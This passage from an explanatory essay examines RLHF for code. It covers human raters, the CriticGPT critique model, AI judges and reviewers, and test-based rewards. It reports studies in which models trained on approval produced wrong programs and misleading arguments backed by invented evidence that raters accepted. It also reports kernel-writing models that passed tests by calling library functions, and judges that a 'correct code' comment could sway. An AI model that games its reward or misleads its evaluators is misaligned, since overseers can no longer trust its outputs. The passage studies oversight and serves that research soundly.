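Two years later, OpenAI applied the method to the wide range of requests that customers make. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a language model that continued text fluently but often failed to do what the user wanted. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

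The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6 per cent of pairs. They preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI also hired a second group of raters, who had not produced any training data or taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of the first 40 people.

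These are all measures of approval, which would also have risen if InstructGPT had only become better at pleasing people. Two further results suggest that it improved in other ways too. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, raters found made-up information in 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers, against 41 per cent of GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with reference answers, InstructGPT's answers were more often both truthful and informative. The paper says in one place that this happened about twice as often, and in another calls the gain small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

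### What made these outputs easy to judge

About 57 per cent of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or for ideas. One of the paper's sample prompts asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. A rater can see at once whether the story follows that plot. Its quality is a matter of taste, which the raters were there to judge. Unlike a program, the story can't fail on an input that the rater hasn't tried.

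Only about 18 per cent of customers' prompts were for classification or question answering, where software can often score the result. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of tasks. These collections lean towards tasks that are easy to specify and score automatically, so they prepared the models for only a small part of what customers wanted. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these models in 78 and 79 per cent of comparisons.

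Summaries are less a matter of taste, since a summary can be false, but a rater can check its accuracy by reading the post, which is usually short. Stiennon and colleagues note that an inaccurate summary is easy to notice and does little harm. They expected more capable systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes, and wanted to extend the method to tasks that people cannot easily evaluate, perhaps with AI systems helping the raters.

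InstructGPT's raters had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the customers who wrote them meant. An answer that matched a rater's guess could still disappoint the customer. The InstructGPT paper therefore claims only that training fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the raters and the researchers who instructed them.

### Preference training alongside automatic checks

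By 2025, several developers were training models with automatic rules in mathematics, logic and competitive programming, where software can check the answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that these developers still stress the need for human feedback on other tasks, such as writing an engaging story, where no rule can verify the creativity, pace and plot. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to rate outputs, even though these companies had the strongest models and could have used them as raters. The hiring shows that the companies thought human judgements were worth paying for, but it doesn't show how much the models gained from them.

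Researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA released 40,476 comparisons, of which 8,857 concern code. The people who rated code had to have worked as software engineers. Three to five people compared each pair, and each gave a short reason. They could search the internet but not ask a language model. Reward models trained on the whole collection scored 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better answer. This was about ten points above the previous best.

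Agreement among the code raters was high, at 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But the researchers calculated it after keeping only the three closest ratings of each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three differed widely. High agreement also does not rule out shared mistakes; the three developers, for example, all preferred the unsafe shell command.

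The instructions for code asked raters to consider, besides the general criteria, whether a program had enough comments and followed an established style. These extra criteria make sense when both programs work, but when one doesn't, they give the rater another reason to choose the better-looking program. Raters could also declare that neither answer was valid, but Wang and colleagues then removed the pair from the data, as happened with the unclear clips in 2017.

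### Training on two simple tests

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effects of training on human approval for code, which is harder to judge. They used DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and problems from APPS, a collection of competition-style programming problems. Each problem has 34 unit tests on average, and they counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

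The model first learned to imitate correct solutions to about 2,100 problems. The researchers would normally have trained a reward model on human ratings next, but no large enough collection existed for these problems. They instead watched how people rated such programs in a pilot study. Raters mostly relied on running a few tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers imitated this by giving a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the untrained model's attempts had passed most often.

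In one APPS problem, people queue at a cinema where a ticket costs 25 roubles, and each holds a single note of 25, 50 or 100. The clerk starts with no money, and the program must determine whether everyone can get a ticket and the right change. A program that only checks whether the total money in the till covers the change would correctly answer yes for the queue 25, 50 and no for the queue 50, 25. It would also answer yes for 25, 50, 50, because the till holds 50 roubles when the third person needs 25 in change. The right answer is no, because those 50 roubles are a single note. A reward based only on the first two queues would give this program full marks.

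Ten university students in computer science or electronic engineering rated the programs. All had experience with Python, and some had entered programming competitions. The researchers had started with 20 students and dropped those who cheated or were careless in a trial round. Students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write tests and run it. They did not know whether a program came from the model before or after RLHF, and no student saw the same problem twice. They rated their confidence that the program was correct on a five-step scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and anything above 50 counted as approval. Students earned $9 for a confident correct answer and $1 for a confident wrong one.

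The ratings covered 250 problems.

| Measure | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by raters | baseline | 14.3 points higher |
| Programs that passed all the tests | baseline | almost unchanged |
| Share of ratings that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time spent on a program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate using only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in the rate cannot come from a change in which problems the model failed.

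In the table, approval rose by 14.3 points and rating errors rose by 14.4. Each additional approval of a wrong program adds an error, while each additional approval of a correct program removes one. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, then practically all of the extra approvals went to wrong programs. In the approval equation, f rose while c and t stayed the same.

The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety among them, so they had not become lazy. They kept some doubt, stating 75 per cent confidence rather than 100 for most of the additional mistakes.

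### How the programs changed

Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater tried. Afterwards, wrong programs often passed all of a rater's three to five tests. The model had never seen those tests, but raters tend to choose small, ordinary inputs, and the simplest tests in APPS use similar ones. In one pair of programs printed in the paper, raters approved the trained model's program, which passed 26.8 per cent of the full test suite, but caught the fault in the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3 per cent.

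The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They contained fewer helper functions, the small named pieces programmers divide a task into, and more tangled branches and loops. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which the programs passed.

After training, the programs also lacked some of the faults that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Before training, the model's program for the cinema problem looked up the banknotes of the previous one or two people in the queue, and raters saw that this goes wrong for those at the front. The trained model's program was still wrong but had no such obvious flaw, and it passed all five tests that the raters wrote.

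The word "mislead" in the paper's title does not have to mean that the model intended to mislead anyone. Training rewarded programs that handled simple inputs, so the model wrote more of them, and the raters happened to check with simple inputs too. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of what they call anthropomorphic misalignment need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions. But for a developer who trusts the ratings, the outcome is equally bad whether or not the model intended it.

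The researchers also tried to detect the incorrect programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Their method did little better than guessing on the model trained on the two simple tests. Deliberately corrupted models may therefore be a poor test of methods meant to catch faults that training produces by accident.

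### A control trained on all the tests

Reinforcement learning might make programs harder to judge regardless of the reward. To check this, Wen and colleagues trained the model again and rewarded a program only if it passed every test for its problem. Raters then judged the resulting programs for 160 of the 250 problems.

This time correctness improved. Approval and the false positive rate rose far less than they had under the two-test reward, and raters became more confident in their verdicts, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. So the training method worked, and the model could learn to write more correct programs when rewarded for doing so. The main experiment had lacked a reward that distinguished correct programs from ones that handle two easy cases.

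The control is the best reason to take the code result seriously, because it changes the reward while keeping the model and task the same. It also shows how much a developer can gain by writing thorough tests.

### How well the stand-in represents raters

During training, the reward came from two easy tests instead of human ratings, so the experiment is partly about weak tests and only partly about human feedback. Wen and colleagues defend the substitution by measuring how closely the two-test reward matched their raters' verdicts. The correlation was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The correlation between one human rater and another was only slightly higher, at 0.63. The correlation between the raters and the full set of tests was 0.49, so passing the two easy tests predicted a person's approval better than being correct did.

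The stand-in matches raters well on average, but it runs programs without reading them, so the model was not penalised for tangled code in training. People do mind tangled code, and many requests in the Apple study were for restructuring. A reward model based on real ratings would probably have trained the model to write tidy programs, some with hidden faults. Raters might catch those faults more easily, as they did in the earlier model's well-organised code, or they might trust tidy code too much. We cannot tell from the experiment which would happen.

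The statistical evidence is thin. Error rates rose for nine of the ten raters, and a test on the size of the change gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual limit for significance. If RLHF had no effect on raters' mistakes, a difference this large would appear in about one experiment in 20. Counting only whether each rater's error rate rose or fell gives somewhat stronger evidence, because at least nine of ten would move the same way by chance about 2 per cent of the time. Both calculations account for chance differences between raters, but not for how much the result would vary if the researchers trained the model again from the start.

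The raters had only ten minutes for each competition problem. They used nine on average before RLHF and 18 seconds more afterwards, so the limit probably cut some of them off, and the increase is a poor measure of how much more time they needed. An expert with an afternoon would surely have found more of the faults, but the raters of InstructGPT and similar systems don't get that long per answer. Wen and colleagues note that much of the feedback companies collect from the public comes from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on it.

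The model was small even for 2024, and it is harder to say how this affected the results. A stronger model solves more problems properly, so it has less to gain from wrong programs that look right. But it can also write more convincing wrong programs for the problems it still can't solve. Competition puzzles are also unusual because they have exact specifications and their difficulty is hidden in rare inputs, while much everyday programming has vaguer specifications and easier logic.

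### The reading experiment and its failed replication

Wen and colleagues' second experiment avoids the problem of the stand-in because its reward models learned from human judgements. A language model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. One reward model had learned from people's ratings of such arguments, the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. Thirty-five raters had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Training with the first reward model raised the share of wrong answers that raters accepted from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent, and training with the second raised it from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. The model's accuracy barely improved with either. After training, the model backed its wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and it contradicted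 itself less often in its arguments.

This would be stronger evidence than the code experiment if the setup were sound. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) had planned to build on the work but found serious problems in its software, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the language model received only the first part of each passage, fewer than 500 tokens. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it classified 86 to 88 per cent of them as not containing enough information to settle the question. The reward models received no passage. The language model therefore usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward models lacked the information to recognise it, so training could teach the language model little except how to sound convincing.

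They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model and gave both models the full passage. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2, which they also had reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed at about 50 in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy ended not far above chance. It still did not fall as the reward rose, although it had fallen when they reran the original setup. The original pattern therefore depended on the model or the prompts as well as on the missing text.

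Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human raters. Their model still got 28 per cent of the questions wrong, and nobody knows whether people would have found those wrong answers more convincing than before. They also did not test the other reward model, which had the same blind spot. But they did show that training against a learned reward model can greatly improve accuracy when both models have the information they need.

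The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because real raters also work with limited time and information. But the raters in their experiment had three minutes with the passage, which the reward models were never given, so the reward models had less information than the people they were meant to represent. Both sides accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They disagree about how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF, and after the rerun the reading experiment is weak evidence on that question.

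The code experiment had a milder version of the same problem. The software cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which shortened them in 30 to 35 per cent of cases. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit encouraged dense programs, which could explain some of the missing helper functions and some of the raters' difficulty.

The limits probably do not explain most of the effect. The control trained on all the tests presumably ran under the same limits, and its false positive rate rose much less. The limits could still have made the two-test reward more harmful, because a model that sees only part of a problem may be able to satisfy the easy tests but not the hard ones. The critics would be somewhat surprised if the limits accounted for most of the result on code. Rerunning that experiment with longer limits would test this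 directly. The critics inspected its setup but did not retrain the model. Their computing budget allowed one run at a time, and each run on the reading task took eight graphics processors about three days.

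## Experiments in helping raters with AI criticism

The students in Wen and colleagues' code experiment had to find faults unaided, and training had removed some of the faults they looked for first. A critique, which is a list of an output's faults written by a person or a model, might have helped them. With a critique, the rater can check a few specific complaints instead of searching the whole program. This makes Leike's claim that judging an output is easier than producing one more plausible for code. But a critique is little use if it leaves out the faults that raters miss, and it does harm if raters believe false complaints.

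### A fault that takes a minute to confirm

An example in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) begins with a request for a Python function that opens a file, but only if the file lies in the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer relied on this check, slightly shortened here:

```python
full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError("Access denied")
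```

The first line works out the file's full path. This defeats paths such as `/safedir/../secrets.txt`, a well-known trick in which the two dots lead back out of the folder. But the second line checks only how the path begins. The file `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` is in a different folder, yet its path also starts with `/safedir`, so the function opens it.

A rater who tries one file in `/safedir` and another in `/home` sees the right result both times. CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques, generated one with a warning that users could defeat the check "by naming directories similarly". A rater who reads this can confirm it in a minute by entering one such path.

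The same comment mentions symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location. The check allows a link inside `/safedir` even though the link can lead to a file outside it. CriticGPT recommended a function that compares whole folder names. Used alone, that function blocks the similarly named folder but not the link, so a rater who confirmed only the first problem might approve a fix that leaves the second.

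False complaints are harder to settle, because a few runs without the alleged fault don't rule it out. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, includes a critique of an encryption program in which at least one comment describes a fault that does not exist. A rater would have to know the encryption library to tell which comments are false. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) collects plausible but invalid review comments to test whether AI can detect them. Some are valid comments that a language model made false, for example by negating them or moving them to the wrong place in the code.

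Evidence of a defect helps only if someone acts on it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed people who supervised coding agents and examined 71 cases in which a task contained a silent defect. In one task the refund logic was wrong, and rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed it. Even participants who had evidence revealing a defect did not always get it fixed.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

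OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, by RLHF on people's ratings of critiques. This could have recreated the original problem, because a rater who can't find the faults in a program will also struggle to tell whether a critique has found them. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by planting bugs, which gave the raters a known answer:

1. A contractor took Python code that ChatGPT had written and edited in a subtle bug. In the paper's illustration, the bug is the shared list `[[]] * n`.
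2. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing the code.
3. The contractor ran an existing critic on the code, and was supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once in three attempts.
4. The contractor then compared several critiques of the code. They scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained trivial or invented complaints, and how good it was overall.
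5. The researchers trained the critic on the overall ratings.

Contractors agreed much more about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about its other qualities. Critics trained without the planted bugs performed far worse, at least when GPT-4 judged them instead of humans. The researchers estimate that a model without the critics' special training would need about 30 times as much computing in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs.

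A long critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to contain false complaints. The researchers therefore added a search step after training. The software wrote 28 candidate critiques for each program and kept the one that scored highest on

$$\text{reward model's score} + k \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

Raising k produces longer critiques, which identify more real bugs but also contain more false alarms, so the developer can choose the balance between them. In the version used for most of the results, the average critique commented on four passages. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best ratings for RLHF. Finding out would have cost too much, because they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings and train a model for every setting.

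### Results against human reviewers

Contractors who also produced training data for ChatGPT wrote the human critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes over each critique, more than six times as long as the CodePrefBench developers spent on a pair of programs. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4 per cent.

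CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than these contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. Contractors who did not know where each critique came from preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80 per cent of the time. The preferences were weaker for naturally occurring errors, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had caught:

| Comparison on naturally occurring errors | How often contractors preferred the first |
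|---|---|
| CriticGPT or an unaided contractor | 62.8% |
| A contractor with CriticGPT or an unaided contractor | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% |

OpenAI announced that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure is from the second row of the table, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. It measures how well other contractors liked the critiques, not how many programs the helped contractors judged correctly.

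McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, in order of importance, why the contractors caught fewer bugs: the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge such as how a particular library works, and some bugs were hard. Better instructions might have partly fixed the first problem. The researchers think some people could surely have outperformed the models of the time, but they wanted to test the people who actually rated ChatGPT.

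The naturally occurring errors are a biased sample, because an error entered the collection only if a rater had noticed it. The sample therefore omits errors that all raters miss, which are the ones that training can exploit. The planted bugs avoid this bias, and they were also more severe on average and harder to spot. But people invented them, and McAleese and colleagues admit that the bugs differ a good deal from the mistakes language models make.

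Contractors who had help started from CriticGPT's list of comments. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. The resulting critiques contained fewer invented faults than the model's. They covered more real problems than the critiques of unaided contractors, but no more than the model's. The contractors therefore mostly filtered the model's comments, and filtering protects the ratings from false alarms but does not catch faults the model missed.

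### Answers that had passed as flawless

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on a large number of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. Whenever CriticGPT flagged a possible problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24 per cent of these cases, the contractor reported that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate trial without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6 per cent of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

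The 24 per cent covers only the answers the critic had criticised, so it does not mean that the critic found four times as many bad answers. If it criticised half of all the answers rated flawless, the contractors lowered the ratings of 12 per cent of the total. If it criticised a quarter, they lowered 6 per cent, no more than the raters without critiques.

Some of the 24 per cent of lower ratings may also be mistakes that the critic caused. OpenAI acknowledges that raters sometimes make mistakes after reading about faults that a model has invented. Still, the contractors did not follow the critic blindly, since they rejected most of its complaints or thought them too minor to matter much.

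### Where a critique did not help

In all these experiments, the researchers assumed that catching more bugs leads to better ratings. In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues describe a direct test of this assumption on competition problems with thorough test suites. ChatGPT rarely solved the harder problems, so the researchers had to generate many programs to find one that passed all the tests. They paired it with one that failed and gave contractors both, with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and could not run either.

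The critiques made no significant difference. Contractors did worse on harder problems, with or without a critique. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because the model had many attempts at solving each problem but the critic had only one at finding the fault. They also used an early critic without the search step. Critiques might still help with such problems, but the result is a reason for caution, because competition problems were also where Wen and colleagues' raters approved so many wrong programs.

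OpenAI also did not test whether a model trained on the assisted ratings writes better code, which would have been expensive. McAleese and colleagues point out that critics could remove some human biases but introduce new consistent ones, which might make RLHF worse. The code was also short, with edited answers averaging about 400 tokens, and the critic could not look at other files. The researchers did not study faults that arise from several distant parts of a program, because such faults are hard to describe in a comment on one line.

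### From critic to code reviewer

In June 2024, OpenAI said it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its rating process. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) later wrote in a company post, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that CriticGPT had been meant for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Its successor can read the whole project and run code. When they gave these abilities to GPT-5, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change.

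The new reviewer serves working programmers, who ignore a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want each comment to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$P(\text{right}) \times \text{saving} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{wrong}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

Suppose that a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment that is right half the time then saves 30 − 5 − 10 = 15 minutes on average. One that is right a fifth of the time loses 9 minutes on average, since 12 − 5 − 16 = −9.

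OpenAI reverses these priorities for the automatic checks it uses during training. No programmer has to read those warnings, so the company accepts more false alarms to catch more mistakes. Human raters fall somewhere in between, because they lose time on every false alarm, but a fault they miss can shape the model.

Authors changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. This rate is a rough measure of usefulness, since people may follow bad advice or ignore good advice. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could treat a review with no complaints as a guarantee that the code is safe.

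### AI judges and the look of code

An AI judge goes further than a critic, because it decides whether the code is good and no person needs to look at it. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether the appearance of code affects such judges. They took 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong solution to each, all by human programmers. They removed the comments and asked models whether each program was correct. Then they changed how the programs looked, without changing the results they compute, and asked again. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o on the Python programs:

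| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| The comment "correct code" at the top | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 87.3% | 55.4% |
| A comment that the author is a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 82.5% |

The approval equation shows what the second row would mean in training. If half of a model's programs are correct, GPT-4o approves about 61 per cent of the programs when they are unchanged and about 71 per cent when the two-word comment "correct code" is added. To gain those ten points without the comment, the model would have to raise its share of correct programs from 50 to about 70 per cent.

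Extra code had a similar effect. When Moon and colleagues added eight functions that the program never used, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 46.7 per cent of the wrong programs instead of 63.5 per cent. Asking it to write test cases before giving a verdict reduced the effect of the "correct code" comment on wrong programs, but the judge then rejected many more correct ones. The judges in the study are all older models, so these rates don't describe current ones. But the experiment shows that a judge can have systematic errors that few people would share, such as trusting a program more because its variables have names like `qkzlpbsidmsm`.

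### AI judges and developers' preferences

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compares AI judges with people directly. The researchers collected about 500 choices by developers in each of three settings. Developers chose between two suggestions for completing the code they were typing, two edits to existing code, or two chatbot answers. Thirteen AI judges then tried to predict the choices. Other people also judged 30 examples from each setting.

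| Agreement with the developer's choice | Completions | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI judge | 68.1% | 56.1% | 67.4% |
| Majority of other people | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The figures overstate how well the judges did, because they exclude every pair on which a judge changed its verdict when the order of the two options was swapped. With those pairs included, the best judge for completions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 55.6 per cent. The human figures are rough, since each is based on 30 examples. But other people matched the developer's choice of edit only two-thirds of the time, which suggests that some of these choices were a matter of taste.

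In chat, judges preferred longer explanations than developers did, and the right length is for developers to decide. The gap in code completion is harder to interpret. Judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code works, and less to whether it is clear. A developer who picks a clear but faulty completion has made a mistake, and a judge that disagrees may be right. Measuring how often a judge agrees with developers therefore can't show whether its disagreements correct their mistakes or reflect poor taste.

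The same difficulty affects attempts to make AI judges agree more with people. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) used a model to analyse cases in which people and an AI judge disagreed, suggest possible reasons for the human choices and turn them into written guidance. They also discarded verdicts that depended on the order of the programs. These and other changes raised a judge's agreement with human preferences from 60.4 to 66.3 per cent. But if the people had overlooked faults in the code, the guidance could lead the judge to miss them too.

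### Judges that use the program

Most judges only read the code, although a person asked to rate a website would click around in it. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent do this before the judge gave its verdict. The agent could press buttons, type and play games for up to 30 steps, and the judge received a recording of what happened as well as the code.

Chi and colleagues tested the method on 6,858 pairs of websites. Users had tried out each pair for between one and ten minutes and then voted for one of the two sites. Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6 per cent of the votes from the code alone, 67.6 per cent with a screenshot added, and 69.1 per cent with the recording. The recording did not improve the predictions of another judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers suspect that this model could not use visual information properly.

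The second test came closer to having a right answer. The researchers derived requirements, such as "the player must be able to stand on platforms", from users' complaints about games that an AI had built for them. For each of the 412 requirements, people confirmed whether a given version of the game met it.

| | Judge that reads the code | Judge that also plays the game |
|---|---|---|
| Broken requirements recognised | 63.0% | 71.1% |
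| Working requirements recognised | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Average of the two | 77.0% | 81.6% |

Playing the game mainly helped the judge notice that something was broken, though the judge still missed 29 per cent of the broken requirements. The requirements came from complaints, so they concern faults that players could see. The test doesn't measure whether a judge would notice hidden faults, such as a website leaking passwords while working perfectly for the user.

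Chi and colleagues also trained a model on the improved judgements, which OpenAI had found too expensive in 2024. They trained two reward models on about 20,000 human votes, one given only the code and the other only recordings, and then used each to train a small language model to build websites. To save money, the recordings for the second stage came from software that clicked and typed at random. The model trained with recordings produced websites that could be built without errors 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 81.3 per cent for the model trained with code. Its websites also contained 35.7 per cent less code, probably because reward models given code tend to score longer code higher.

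This is the most direct evidence that better information improves training on human preferences. The voters had used the websites, and a reward model given recordings has more of what they saw, unlike the reward models in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. The gain in quality is less certain than the gain in working websites, because the two trained models produced websites of comparable quality and an automated judge made the comparison. The researchers left games out of the training because random clicking rarely gets far in a game.

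### Errors removed and errors shared

AI judges and critics remove some of the raters' errors and add others. How much they help depends on whether they miss the same faults as the raters. Suppose that a rater misses half the faults in a program and a critic misses 40 per cent. If their misses are independent, both overlook 20 per cent. If the rater misses everything that the critic does, both overlook 40 per cent, and the rater contributes only by rejecting the critic's false alarms.

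People and models seem to miss different faults when finding them depends on knowledge, as with the security pairs in CodePrefBench. OpenAI's contractors lacked knowledge that the critics had about some libraries. People have the advantage elsewhere, since they can easily disregard a comment that says "correct code".

The overlap between the judge and the model it judges is more worrying. At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so a gap in its knowledge could cause a fault and also keep the reviewer from noticing it. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing the model's reviews of code written by people with its reviews of code written by the model. Authors changed their code after 53 per cent of the comments on human work and 46 per cent of those on the model's work. The researchers conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. But with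 less computing per review, its ability to find known problems declined faster on the model's code than on people's. People had already identified these problems, so the comparison could not include faults that both people and the model had missed.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set. Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at three levels of effort, and could write and run their own tests. Even the best combination of model and effort accepted 45 per cent of the wrong changes. Across all nine combinations, the reviewers accepted wrong changes in 290 of 495 reviews (59 per cent) and rejected correct ones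 in only 27 of 315 (9 per cent).

These reviewers made the same kind of mistake as the human raters, approving wrong code far more often than they rejected correct code. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67 per cent of the wrong changes at low effort but only 45 per cent at high effort. It was more likely to accept a wrong change when it recalled Django's official fix, perhaps because the change resembled that fix.

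Two of the three authors are from a company whose software uses AI reviewers in this way. For 32 of the 55 changes classified as wrong, the original request may not have required what the strict test checked, so some of the approvals may have been reasonable. Without those 32, the benefit of more effort was no longer statistically clear. No human reviewers took part, so the study cannot show how many of the accepted faults a person would have caught.

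## What has happened where tests replaced raters

The AI reviewers in the Django study approved many changes that a stricter set of tests rejected. Developers can use such tests in training too, so that neither a person nor an AI judge has to rate the code. In its usual form, this verifiable reward for a program C is

$$R(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C(I_j) = O_j \text{ for every test } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

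where I_j is the input of test j and O_j is the output that the test expects.

Tests are much faster than raters. The CodePrefBench developers needed almost eight minutes to judge a pair of short functions, while a computer can run a hundred small tests on each in seconds. Tests are also consistent, since the same program normally gets the same result. They aren't affected by how a program looks, either. Adding the comment "correct code" led GPT-4o to approve more wrong programs, but a comment doesn't change what a program returns. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their model for passing every test instead of only the two simplest, it learned to write correct programs more often.

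However, somebody has to write the tests. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026), which gives the formula above, notes that the reward is reliable only if the test suite is complete and its expected outputs are right. If a new problem comes without tests, software cannot compute the reward. RLHF was meant for people who can't specify in advance what they want, but writing tests requires them to do so.

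### Splitting a bill

Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a restaurant bill as evenly as possible among a group of people, in whole cents. A model writes:

```python
def split_bill(cents, people):
    return [cents // people] * people
```

The double slash divides and drops the remainder, so the function loses a cent when three people split a dollar. The next version is correct, because it hands out the leftover cents, starting from the end of the list:

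```python
def split_bill(cents, people):
    share, extra = divmod(cents, people)
    return [share] * (people - extra) + [share + 1] * extra
```

Here is how the two functions do on four tests.

| Test | Expected output | Wrong function | Correct function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cents, 3 people | 30, 30, 30 | Passes | Passes |
| 100 cents, 4 people | 25, 25, 25, 25 | Passes | Passes |
| 50 cents, 1 person | 50 | Passes | Passes |
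| 100 cents, 3 people | 34, 33, 33 | Fails with 33, 33, 33 | Fails with 33, 33, 34 |

The first three tests are too lenient because they only use bills that divide evenly. The fourth catches the missing cent, but it also requires the first person to pay the extra cent, which the user never asked for. Both functions get a reward of 1 with the first three tests and 0 with all four, so training on either suite doesn't favor the correct function.

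A better fourth test would check that the three shares add up to 100 and differ by at most one cent. It would accept every correct answer, whoever pays the extra cent. But it takes more thought to write, because the tester has to work out which details matter to the user. Programmers who test their own code seldom need to do this, since they already know where their function puts the extra cent.

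Some requirements concern how a program produces its output, not the output itself. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that had to write their own kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. Some models instead called ready-made functions from PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and passed the tests because the output was correct.

### Training on lenient tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang measured how much lenient tests harm training. Zhang trained copies of a small model on the same 250 Python exercises. Half earned reward by passing the exercises' original tests, about three per exercise, and the other half by passing a separate set of automatically generated tests, about 105 per exercise. Everything else was the same, and Zhang ran each version five times.

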